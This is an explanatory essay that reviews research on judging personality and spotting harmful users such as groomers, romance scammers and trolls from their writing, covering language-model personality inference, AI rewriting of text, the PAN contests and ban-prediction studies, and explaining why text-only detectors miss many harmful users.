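Language models can use context that word counters ignore, so we might expect them to do better. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire scores, which is stronger than the word categories achieved in the earlier experiment but still weak.

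*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on transcripts of 555 interviews with American adults, including firefighters, hospital patients and students. Interviewers asked about the previous day, difficult experiences and how people coped with them, and the transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words. The study compared the models' personality scores with the results of a ten-statement Big Five questionnaire, which 518 of the participants had completed. The highest correlation for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and the highest for a single statement was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy".

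Yet the scores were very consistent. The researchers ran 50 of the transcripts through GPT-4.1 mini three times, shuffling the segments, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical scores. Agreement on the five traits ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. It was 1.00 for conscientiousness, even though the model's scores for that trait had little to do with what people said about themselves.

Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives the same answer each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A program that rated people's honesty by the number of letters in their username would be reliable but not valid. A measure can't be valid without being reliable, because a score that changes at random from one run to the next can't track anything closely. Reliability proves little by itself, but it is much easier to test, because we can run a detector twice without knowing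 anything about the people it scores. Sanchez Viera and Khoury's finding that 100 tweets are enough for a stable score is about reliability.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested whether models' personality scores were consistent and whether they matched people's own questionnaires, using two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro the same question repeatedly, its scores agreed at 0.90 to 0.98. Gemini's scores also correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.58 to 0.83 when averaged over the two years. But scores combined across both models and both years correlated with the questionnaires at only 0.13 to 0.23.

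Marengo and colleagues interpret the agreement between models as a sign that both detect the same real signals, which may be partly true. But models trained on similar text can also learn the same stereotype of how an extravert writes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses would be. A platform that ran three language models over someone's posts could easily get the same wrong verdict from all three.

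Some of the blame belongs to the questionnaires. The one Marengo and colleagues used has just two statements per trait, and short questionnaires are noisy. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, roughly according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire)

The questionnaire's reliability for agreeableness was only 0.32, so even a perfect detector would have reached a correlation of about 0.57. Correcting for this raises the correlation for agreeableness from 0.14 to 0.24 and gives a range of 0.18 to 0.31 across all five traits. The correction is justified, but the correlations are still low.

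The direction of the models' errors also depended on the kind of text. On Facebook posts, the models rated people as less agreeable and conscientious than the people rated themselves. On the interviews, Zhu and colleagues found far too many high scores for both traits. A company that chose its cut-off using one kind of text could flag far too many or too few people on another.

### Better results, and what they require

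Other studies from 2026 report much higher correlations. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a language model held 20 short chats with each of 33 people. Each chat began with a question designed to bring out one of the Big Five traits, such as "Tell me about the last time someone asked you for help or a favor" for agreeableness. The model asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A second model then read all 20 chats and scored the person's traits. The correlations between these scores and those from a 50-statement questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

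Asking people about themselves works better than reading whatever they happen to post, partly because an interviewer can raise a topic and ask again if the answer is vague. Someone can write 500 comments about camera lenses without ever mentioning what they do when a friend needs help. But some of the advantage arises because people describing how they behave are doing much the same thing as when they fill in a questionnaire. The researchers are therefore partly comparing two self-descriptions, and a person who wrongly believes they are generous will look generous in both.

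The figures are also very uncertain because there were only 33 participants. The 0.38 is an estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) challenge the pessimistic results more strongly in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They gave seven commercial language models transcripts of people's recorded spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others. The average across the models did best, and the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports just over 160 participants. It says the study did not compare the models with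 judgements by friends or family, although it opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your family does.

Language can reveal a good deal about personality, even when nobody asks about traits. How much it reveals seems to depend on what people are talking about. In a related study, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, people were given one minute to describe the most important event of their day, including "how you behaved, and how you felt". Those diaries averaged 120 words, no more than the texts in van der Vegt's experiment, but they were about the speaker's own conduct and feelings. *From direct scoring to cue integration* cautions against treating diaries, interviews and social media posts as interchangeable, because they invite people to say different things about themselves. Newer models probably help as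 well, since the University of Michigan reports that older text-analysis methods did much worse on the same recordings.

Training also makes a large difference. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (October 2026) returned to the interviews on which prompting had failed. When Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5 mini, for scores, it still reached a correlation of no more than 0.16. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the transcripts, together with the participants' questionnaire scores, and tested it on the other 20%. In the better of two runs, the correlation rose to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, so the interviews contained more information about those traits than the earlier 0.27 suggested. The correlation for openness was slightly below zero.

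The 0.72 may partly reflect differences between the groups of people studied. The participants came from five studies whose interviewers asked different questions, so a model can easily tell a firefighter from a student. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by recognising the group without learning much about the individual. This is more plausible because, in another of the paper's experiments, a simpler method based on embeddings predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people than on 414. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an untuned setting may explain that result, and they recommend testing on new groups of people.

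| Study | What people wrote or said | Method | Correlation with questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Vegt and colleagues | Two texts of about 120 words | Single word categories | 0.20 at most |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook posts | Prompted language models | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | Interviews about stress and coping | Prompted language models | 0.25 at most for a whole trait |
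| Matšenas and colleagues | Chats designed to bring out each trait | Prompted language models | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | The same interviews about stress and coping | Model trained on questionnaire scores | −0.14 to 0.72 |

Several of the models in these studies are small or well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so simple prompting may work better with newer models. But a platform that wants to judge its users mostly has their posts, which resemble the Facebook data more than the guided chats. It could train a model only if thousands of users filled in a personality questionnaire honestly, and people who intend to cheat others have an obvious reason not to. The language-model studies in the table also measured the Big Five, so their successes do not show that a model can recognise callousness or manipulation in someone who is trying to hide it.

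### How many people a correlation of 0.3 misses

A correlation of 0.3 is less useful for picking out individuals than researchers' usual label for it, "moderate", suggests. Suppose a platform wants to find the 100 of its 1,000 users who are highest in psychopathy. Its detector's scores correlate at 0.3 with the users' true levels, about what Peters and Matz achieved for the Big Five, and it flags the 100 users with the highest scores. If the scores and the true levels both follow a bell curve, the detector will find only about 22 of the 100 users the platform was looking for and miss the other 78. Choosing 100 users at random would find 10 on average.

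The detector misses so many because a weak correlation pulls people's predicted scores towards the average. The 100 users highest in psychopathy are, on average, about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their *predicted* scores average only 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53, standard deviations above it. That puts a typical member of the group ahead of about 70% of all users, but the detector flags only the top 10%. If the platform flagged 300 people instead of 100, it would still find only about half of the group.

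| Correlation between predicted and true scores | Found, out of the true top 100 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 83 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 68 |
| 0.7 | 47 | 53 |

Even at 0.7, close to the best result for any trait in these studies, the detector misses more than half of the people it is meant to find.

These figures are for finding people with a *trait*, but a platform wants to find people who do harm, and the two are only loosely related. In the Reddit study, successful psychopathy had a correlation of 0.34 with self-reported incivility. If a detector's scores are related to conduct only through the trait, their correlation with conduct is 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.1. At that level, flagging 100 users would find about 13 of the 100 most uncivil, three more than flagging at random.

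Cerulli and colleagues suggest that dark traits may lead to aggression mainly in certain situations, such as when people feel anonymous and unsupervised. If so, better personality scores would be of limited help. Even a detector that measured character perfectly would have missed Dana, the fraudster in the camera forum.

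## Why do some harmful users write in ordinary language?

Dana's adverts looked ordinary because a false advert has to look like a true one. Other harmful users do harm by being friendly. Some use harmless words that mean something else to the reader, or do the harm where it leaves no text. Others are ordinary people having a bad day, so their past writing is ordinary too. People can also disguise their style, or lose it by accident when they ask an AI model to tidy up their writing. A better text detector would help with only some of these problems.

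### Friendliness as a method

Child grooming depends on winning a child's trust, so much of what the adult writes doesn't sound like abuse. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka, 2012) examined 75 chats from Perverted Justice, an American group whose volunteers posed as children online and published the conversations after the adults were convicted. A psychologist divided each chat into six stages. The longest was relationship forming, in which the adult asks about things like school and hobbies. It filled about 40% of the lines, compared with 24% for sexual talk and 17% for arranging to meet.

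The researchers then used LIWC to find which kinds of words set each stage apart from the other five. Arranging to meet had nine distinguishing categories, including words about time and movement. Relationship forming had only four, including sexual words, which were rarer in this stage. Gupta and colleagues expect a classifier to have trouble recognising it. But they compared the stages only with one another, so their results don't show how much a groomer's small talk differs from a well-meaning relative's.

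Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, used a language model to label about 160,000 conversations as positive or negative in tone. It labelled the groomer's messages positive in 47% of the grooming conversations, and labelled 26% of the other conversations positive. The comparison is uneven because they gave the model only the groomer's side of grooming conversations but both sides of the others. Even so, a friendly tone did not indicate that a conversation was safe in this collection, since groomers took part in 3.6% of all the conversations and 6.3% of the positive ones.

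A detector that treats warmth as a sign of safety, as Sanchez Viera and Khoury's regression did, would rate a groomer as safer for repeatedly complimenting a child. *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022) describes offenders who use a stream of positive statements to create a bond quickly. *I was so afraid all you wanted from me was sex* describes "polite" groomers who seem to leave every decision to the child.

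Not all groomers use ordinary language to hide their intent. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* summarises research by Kloess and colleagues on real grooming conversations, in which some offenders built trust gradually and others raised sex immediately. A text-only detector is much more likely to catch the direct ones.

Romance fraudsters also need people to like them. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on romance fraud, describes how fraudsters write formal, polite messages early on, use flattery and pet names throughout the scam, and call themselves "honest" and "sincere". *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) analysed 2,570 victims' accounts of scams in which the fraudster builds a relationship and then recommends a fake investment. In 291 of the 1,427 accounts that described how the relationship developed, the scammer began with casual,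 friendly conversation. In 278, the scammer built trust by sharing personal stories, showing empathy and keeping in regular contact.

Scammers gain trust partly by writing what real friends write. *Victim as a Service* (2025) sorts the trust-building sentences in scam chats into nine categories, including expressions of friendship and talk of shared experiences. Some other categories contain warning signs that a careful reader might notice, such as false urgency and fake prizes. But even professionals can mistake a scammer's messages for genuine ones. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, a therapist whose clients had lost money to scammers admits to getting drawn in too, "'cause it sounds so convincing".

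*Trusted traffickers and prosocial humanities* makes a similar point about "loverboy" traffickers, who court someone for a long time before coercing them. Until the coercion starts, an outsider can't tell the relationship from an ordinary romance.

People who run covert influence campaigns post under false identities to sway public opinion, so they also need to seem normal. An account that claims to belong to a nurse in Ohio is useful only if it sounds like one, so many of its posts may be about night shifts and the weather.

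### Harmless words with a harmful meaning

The question "Any plans this weekend?" is friendly from a classmate but worrying from a 45-year-old stranger who has just asked a 13-year-old when her parents will be out.

In *The Communicative Modus Operandi of Online Child Sexual Groomers*, Lorenzo-Dus, Kinzel and Di Cristofaro (2020) looked for phrases used by many groomers in 622 Perverted Justice chats, which contained 3.3 million words by groomers. They first picked out the 127 content words spread most evenly across the chats. Only 31 of these seemed to serve a grooming purpose, and only two of the 31 were sexually explicit.

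The researchers then identified 70 three-word combinations that groomers regularly used to further the abuse. Fifteen had sexual wording, but others were as bland as "tell me about" and "this weekend plans". Only 16 of the 70 always served the same purpose, so the researchers had to read the surrounding conversation to work out the purpose of the rest. They read about 5,000 extracts in all. A filter that searched only for these combinations would also flag many people making small talk.

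Context matters for cruder kinds of harm too. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) studied 16.5 million comments on CNN's website, where readers could flag posts that broke the rules. Negative words made up 3.7% of the flagged posts and 3.4% of the others. That difference is tiny given how much posts vary. A random flagged post would have a higher share of negative words than a random unflagged one only about 52% of the time.

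Counts of negative words miss off-topic provocation as well as sarcasm. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, experts labelled the comment "I think Ted Cruz has a very good chance of becoming president" as trolling. The words are unobjectionable, but the discussion was about whether women should vote for Hillary Clinton.

People can also agree on a code. If everyone in a group chat knows that "send her flowers" means flooding a woman's inbox with abuse, outsiders will read it as a kind suggestion.

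### Harm that leaves no public text

Some harm happens where a detector can't read it. Grooming usually takes place in private chats, as Hamm and McKeever point out. A groomer's public posts may contain only remarks about football, and a detector that reads only those posts will miss the private chats. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues add that groomers also use images and tell children to delete the conversations.

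The harm can also happen on another service. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance-baiting, another name for the scams that combine a relationship with a fake investment. The victim may meet the scammer on a dating site and lose the money on a fraudulent trading site. The dating site has a record of the scammer's compliments but not of the loss.

Other users do harm through votes and reports. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who received downvotes later posted worse comments and downvoted others more often. Someone could drive a newcomer off a forum without writing anything, by downvoting all their posts or repeatedly reporting them for things they never did.

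Dana's fraud is partly an example of this. Her adverts were public, but the harm came from not sending the lenses, which she would never mention in her own posts. The first written evidence would be a buyer's complaint, and a detector that scores Dana by her own words would miss it.

### Ordinary people in bad situations

Personality detectors look for people with a lasting tendency to do harm, but much of the harm online may come from people without one. Cheng and colleagues tested this with an experiment on trolling.

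Researchers recruited 667 Americans through Mechanical Turk to take a quiz meant to change their mood and then join an online discussion. Half the participants got easy questions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and answered 11.2 out of 15 correctly on average. The other half got harder ones, such as "DEANYON", and averaged 1.9. The software then told them how they compared with a supposed average of eight. On a questionnaire where higher scores mean a worse mood, the group with easy questions scored 12.2 and the group with harder ones scored 40.8.

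Everyone then read a short article arguing that women should vote for Clinton rather than Bernie Sanders, and had to leave at least one comment. Half of each group saw three hostile comments already under the article, and the other half saw three mild ones. Two experts judged the 791 new comments without knowing which group they came from. They counted a comment as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or meant to provoke an angry response.

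Among people who had taken the easy quiz and seen mild comments, 35% of the comments they wrote were trolling. The hard quiz or the hostile comments alone raised this to just under half, and the two together raised it to 68%. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, so differences in personality are unlikely to explain the result.

The 35% figure shows how broad this definition of trolling is. The participants were also paid, had to comment, and wrote under random usernames, which may have made them more careless than usual. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people readily become unpleasant, but it doesn't show that doing badly on a quiz would lead anyone to stalk someone.

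Something similar seems to happen outside experiments, in the CNN comments, where trolling is measured by whether readers flagged a post. About 26% of flagged posts came from users with no flags in earlier discussions. A newcomer's post had a 2% chance of being flagged when none of the first four posts in the thread had been, and a 49% chance when all four had. People fight more over some topics than others, which probably accounts for part of this gap.

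Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict which posts readers would flag. As in Sanchez Viera and Khoury's Reddit data, the setting was more informative than the person. The preceding posts in the discussion gave an AUC of 74%, while the user's whole record of flagged posts gave 66%. Combining the preceding posts with the user's most recent behaviour gave 77%, and adding everything else, including the full record, raised that only to 78%.

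The CNN figures probably exaggerate how much the situation matters, because the researchers left banned users, the people most likely to be habitual trolls, out of most of the analysis. Some users with clean records may also have trolled before without anyone reporting it. When experts reread 500 posts, half of them flagged, they agreed that almost all the flagged posts were trolling, but about a third of the trolling they found had no flag.

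Cerulli and colleagues later found that people who are often targets of incivility write more toxic comments themselves, which is less direct evidence for the same point.

People can also do harm because of situations far worse than a bad mood. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, romance-baiting depends on trafficked or coerced workers in scam compounds, who each manage dozens of conversations at once. A dating site would therefore learn very little about the fraud from even a perfect assessment of the typist's character.

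Harmful users who write in ordinary language are hard for a text-only detector to catch because someone's past writing mostly shows what they are usually like. If a user is usually pleasant, giving the detector more of their old posts will only increase its confidence that they are harmless.

### Writing for the moderators

Some harmful users write politely to get past the moderators and software they know are reading. Groomers are friendly in order to win over the child, but Hamm and McKeever note that they may also change their tactics to avoid detection. Nobody knows how common such evasion is, because a user who does it well looks the same as one with nothing to hide. Polite wording does not always mean good intentions, and Twitter users whom human readers judged to be hateful even used fewer hate words than other people.

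Moderation can produce the same result even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose a platform has 100 harmful users, of whom 60 write crudely and 40 write politely. Its filter leads it to ban 90% of the crude users and 5% of the polite ones. That leaves six crude users and 38 polite ones, so the polite share of harmful users rises from 40% to 86%. A researcher who studied the remaining users might wrongly conclude that most harmful people write politely, because the filter had removed most of those who don't. By contrast, a detector trained on the banned users would learn mostly from people who write crudely.

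### When AI rewrites the text

People increasingly ask AI models to polish what they write, and the models remove some of the personal style that detectors rely on. The most thorough evidence comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), which reports three studies covering more than 880,000 texts.

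In the first study, researchers tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts from 2018 onwards. After the release of ChatGPT, writers in all three groups became more alike in the complexity of their writing. Because that could be a coincidence, the researchers also had three language models rewrite human texts from before ChatGPT. In most of these tests, the variance in complexity fell significantly, by 21% to 50%. The meaning hardly changed. For 87% of the texts, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

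The second study tested whether software could still infer things about writers after AI had rewritten their texts. The researchers trained classifiers on original texts by people who had answered questionnaires about themselves, then ran the classifiers on the AI-rewritten versions. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number, where 1 is perfect.

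| What the classifier predicted | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (Big Five) | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

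Sourati and colleagues describe an average drop of about six points. The classifiers were not far above guessing to begin with, so for most of these traits they lost between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing. A platform could recover some of this loss by training its classifier on AI-edited text, which the researchers didn't try.

Rewriting also made people look older, more agreeable and less extraverted than they were. A detector that treats low agreeableness as a warning sign would therefore probably rate someone as slightly safer after an AI model rewrote their posts.

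In the third study, the researchers checked individual links between words and traits and found that some remained after rewriting. Swearing, for instance, was still related to openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Negative-emotion words were still related to neuroticism but no longer to agreeableness. Sourati and colleagues count a link as lost once it stops being statistically significant, which makes some losses look larger than they are. For example, the correlation between pronouns and extraversion counts as lost, but it only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

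The models in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5, are old, but newer ones also flatten people's style. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and measured 13 features of style before and after. When asked simply to improve the story, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while vocabulary became more varied. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

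Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewritten story to its original by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. The texts were only about 244 words long, and longer ones might keep more of their author's style.

Most people who use AI writing tools have nothing to hide. They may be writing in a second language, or want a complaint to their landlord to sound professional. A platform therefore can't treat polished writing as suspicious, but a detector that counts words might do so anyway. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports that AI-assisted messages scored lower than unaided ones on LIWC's "authenticity" measure, which psychologists associate with honesty. A detector that used this measure would treat help with grammar as a small sign of deceit.

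AI models can also write the whole conversation. In an experiment from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, people chatted with a human or with a language model posing as one. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, while only 18% did what the human partners asked. When a model writes the messages, their style reflects the model and reveals almost nothing about the person who set it up.

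### What a better reader could catch

Improving how detectors interpret text would help most with words whose meaning depends on context. A language model given the whole conversation and the two people's approximate ages can distinguish a classmate's question about the weekend from a stranger's. It could also learn a group's code if given enough messages and records of what happened next.

Some harmful users rely on friendliness, and a text detector could still catch some of them because a groomer eventually has to ask for secrecy or a meeting, and a romance fraudster has to bring up money. Hamm and McKeever trained a small language model that identified nearly all the grooming conversations in their collection, including those with a positive tone. But early in a conversation, before the groomer or fraudster has asked for anything, their messages may look the same as a kind stranger's.

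Careful or AI-polished writing is a smaller obstacle for a detector that relies on what people say rather than how they say it. Sourati's rewrites kept the original meaning, and polite wording doesn't remove a threat. If the content is also innocuous, analyzing the text more closely won't help.

Even a better text detector can't find harm that left no text. A platform would need other evidence, such as payment records, votes or complaints from victims. A detector also can't find signs of a bad day in posts that someone wrote before it happened. It could detect that a discussion is turning nasty, as Cheng's model did, but that prediction is about the discussion and reveals little about the character of anyone in it.

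## Does reading a user's whole message history solve the problem?

A longer history makes a text-only detector's scores steadier, and it can reveal patterns that no single message contains. But if a harmful user's writing is innocuous throughout, reading more of it makes the detector's wrong score steadier without correcting it.

### Noise shrinks, bias stays

A single message is a poor sample of how someone writes. Greg, who swears at his printer, sends plenty of messages with no swearing in them, and Dana, the courteous fraudster, once joked about murdering a friend. If a detector scores many messages and averages the results, such accidents tend to cancel out. We can split the average into three parts:

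average score = how harmful the user is + bias + noise

Noise is the random part of the error. Its typical size is σ/√n, where n is the number of messages and σ is how much the user's scores vary from one message to the next, so quadrupling the number of messages halves the noise. In practice it shrinks more slowly, because messages from the same evening tend to resemble each other. Bias is the lasting gap between how harmful someone is and how harmful their writing looks, and reading more messages doesn't reduce it.

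Suppose a detector flags anyone whose average score is above 0.40. In the long run, Dana's messages average 0.30 and Greg's average 0.50, and each person's scores vary by about 0.20 from message to message. If this variation follows a bell curve, the chances of flagging them are as follows.

| Messages scored | Typical noise in the average | Chance of flagging Dana | Chance of flagging Greg |
|---|---|---|---|
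| 1 | 0.20 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 16% | 84% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 1 in 3.5 million | almost 100% |

Reading 100 messages instead of one makes the detector's scores more reliable but no more valid. The detector has a fair chance of catching Dana by luck from one message, but practically none from 100. With 100 messages, it is also practically certain to flag Greg, who has harmed nobody.

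Software can also compare the messages in a user's history instead of averaging their scores. Suppose a man on a gaming platform tells one girl that he is 14 and, a week later, tells another that he is 17. Each message is unremarkable alone, but the two contradict each other. A detector that scores messages separately will miss the contradiction, however many messages it processes, while software that compares them might catch it. It might also detect that he asks every new friend the same three questions in the same order: which school they go to, when their parents get home, and whether they use another chat app.

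Dana's history contains no such pattern. Before the fraud, she wrote only courteous posts about cameras, and those posts are probably why her buyers trusted her.

### Predicting bans

*Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) addresses how much history a platform needs in practice. The researchers tried to predict from people's first few comments whether moderators would eventually ban them. (Cheng also led the later trolling experiment with the quiz.) Disqus, which runs comment sections, gave the researchers 18 months of complete data from CNN, the political news site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN, covering 1.7 million users and nearly 40 million posts.

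In this study, a harmful user is someone whom moderators permanently banned. The researchers left out people with fewer than five posts, people with more than one ban, and anyone who had posted a link, to exclude spammers. The last rule would also exclude a fraudster who links to a fake shop. That left 10,476 banned users on CNN and about 700 on each of the other sites. Banned users post far more than others (264 posts on CNN, against 22 for the average user), so a classifier could have done well just by counting posts. To prevent this, the researchers matched each banned user with a similarly active user who had never been banned.

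The classifier then used each person's first ten posts and what had happened around them. The table gives the resulting AUCs.

| Information used | CNN | IGN | Breitbart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone: length, readability, LIWC categories | 62% | 67% | 58% |
| Activity alone: posts per day, posts per discussion, votes given | 66% | 65% | 64% |
| Community response alone: votes received, reports, replies | 75% | 72% | 69% |
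| Moderators' deletions alone | 75% | 73% | 72% |
| Text and activity | 73% | 74% | 66% |
| Text, activity and community response | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| All four | 84% | 83% | 78% |

Text was the weakest of the four on CNN and Breitbart, and on IGN it was only slightly better than activity. Banned users wrote a little differently from other users. They swore slightly more, used fewer positive words and hedged less, but showed no consistent difference in negative-emotion words.

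A second text-only method, which learned from pairs of neighbouring words, did better, with AUCs of 65% to 72%. But when Cheng and colleagues trained it on one site and tested it on another, its average AUC fell to 58%, while the classifier with all four kinds of information still reached 74%. The text-only method had apparently learned much more about each site's vocabulary than about what gets people banned in general.

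The community's response is also partly a judgement of the text, because people vote on what they read. But those readers know what the discussion is about, so they can recognise "Ouch, ya got me. What's Google?" as an attempt to bait someone, which can't be detected by counting words. A modern language model given the whole discussion might recover some of the information that the votes provided in 2015.

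The moderators' deletions are weaker evidence because the same people delete posts and issue bans. Moderators also became less tolerant of the users they eventually banned, and were more likely to delete a post near the end of such a user's time on the site than one of similar estimated quality near the beginning. A record of deletions therefore reflects a person's reputation as well as their conduct.

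Moderation may also have made some users worse. The researchers paired users whose first five posts were of similar quality. In each pair, moderators had removed at least four of one user's five posts and no more than one of the other's. The users with more removals later wrote worse posts. However, the researchers estimated quality with a classifier whose AUC was only 70%, so some pairs may have been less similar than they looked.

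Longer histories added little. With five posts the AUC was already 80%, and it peaked at around ten. Recent posts were also more useful than old ones. When the researchers used five consecutive posts, predictions got worse the further those posts were from the ban. If people change, or a community's view of them changes, averaging someone's whole history gives the least informative posts as much weight as the latest ones.

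### The banned users who drew less attention

The overall AUC hides a large difference between two kinds of banned user. About half had lost most of their posts to moderators. The others, who had lost fewer than half, spread their comments over more discussions, attracted less attention and wrote about twice as many posts before the ban. For the first half of their time on the site, moderators deleted their posts about as rarely as those of people who were never banned.

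The classifier caught 99% of the users with many deletions but only 41% of those with few. Giving the second group more weight in training raised the 41% to 57%. A separate classifier, trained only to tell this group from other users, caught 83% with an AUC of 79%. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, it would also flag roughly four in ten harmless users at that catch rate.

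Moderators eventually noticed even these quieter users. The study counted anyone who provoked arguments without ever getting banned as harmless, so the 41% doesn't cover them, and the figure for such people is probably lower. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some users may start fights "while maintaining a normal appearance". They also found users who had many posts deleted, improved for a while and then got worse again without being banned, and suspect that moderators should have banned many of them.

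### The PAN contests

PAN is a series of contests in which research teams test their software on the same collection of texts. Two past contests measured how well the software could identify harmful users from little more than what they wrote.

The 2012 contest was about grooming. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* describes the task as finding the person in a chat who is trying to persuade others to provide a sexual favour. The predators in the data were adults who had talked to Perverted Justice's volunteers, as in the grooming studies described earlier. One entrant's paper, *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, reports that the training data held 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, of whom 142 were predators. Most users can have appeared in only one or two conversations, and the organisers had cut long chats into pieces of at most 150 messages, so entrants were not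 judging whole histories.

The best of the 16 teams scored 0.935 on a measure called F0.5, which combines precision and sensitivity but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × sensitivity / (0.25 × precision + sensitivity)

A detector with 98% precision and 79% sensitivity would get this score while missing 21% of the predators. If we swap the two figures, so that it misses only 2%, the score drops to 0.82. The measure makes sense if police will act on the results, but a high F0.5 doesn't mean that the detector missed few predators.

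Teams also had to identify the lines that revealed the predator. The best score was only 0.476, on a measure weighted towards sensitivity, and the team that won the first task scored almost zero. PAN had given no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming, so the low scores partly reflect a vague task. They also fit the earlier finding that much of what a groomer writes is small talk.

The 2021 contest gave teams much more text per person, with 200 tweets from each of 300 English-language and 300 Spanish-language users (Rangel, De La Peña Sarracén and colleagues, 2021, *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter Task at PAN 2021*). Half of each group were "hate speech spreaders", meaning people with more than ten tweets that human readers had labelled hateful. The best of 66 teams classified 75% of the English-language users and 85% of the Spanish-language users correctly, compared with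 50% for guessing. The average team managed 64% and 78%. A simple method that counted short sequences of letters got 69% and 83%, close to the best results.

The test sets had only 100 users per language, so the true accuracy of the best English system could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 83%. Picking the top scorer from 66 teams also favours one that got lucky. Across all teams, the systems missed 34% of spreaders in English and 17% in Spanish, and wrongly flagged 39% of the other users in English and 28% in Spanish.

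A shortage of text is unlikely to explain these errors. Sanchez Viera and Khoury's word-count scores had largely settled after 100 tweets, and these teams had twice as many. The label should also have helped, since it was based on what people tweeted and didn't depend on what they had done elsewhere. Rangel and colleagues conclude that software can identify spreaders "with high precision" from text alone. That is hard to reconcile with the false alarms, which they also warn about.

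They found users by searching for hateful words and looking through the networks of known haters, then labelled them by counting their hateful tweets. Someone who worked against a minority in polite language might have been left out of the collection or labelled a non-spreader. The missed spreaders in the results are therefore people whom human readers could recognise from their tweets.

PAN's contests no longer involve judging whether a user is harmful. The 2026 tasks listed on CLEF's *PAN* page include detecting AI-written text, watermarking and finding plagiarism. A related series, eRisk, still tests early detection from people's writing, but *eRisk 2026* is about depression and aims to find people who may need help. To detect harmful users, researchers and companies have turned to language models and to systems that follow conversations as they happen.

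### Following a chat as it happens

A detector that needs the whole chat flags grooming too late to prevent abuse. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) therefore presents one that runs BERT on a window of the latest 50 messages each time a new message arrives. It raises an alarm when enough of the last ten windows look like grooming (five, in the main test), so one odd exchange doesn't set it off. Raising that threshold makes the alarms more often correct, but they come later and the detector misses more groomers.

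The detector never declares an ongoing chat safe, because a groomer could then keep to harmless conversation until the detector stopped checking. But every new window gives a harmless chat another chance to trigger an alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% per 100 messages, and the chances are independent, two friends who exchange 10,000 messages have nearly a 10% chance of setting one off. More messages make an alarm that looks for a single bad stretch more likely to go off, even though they would make an average steadier.

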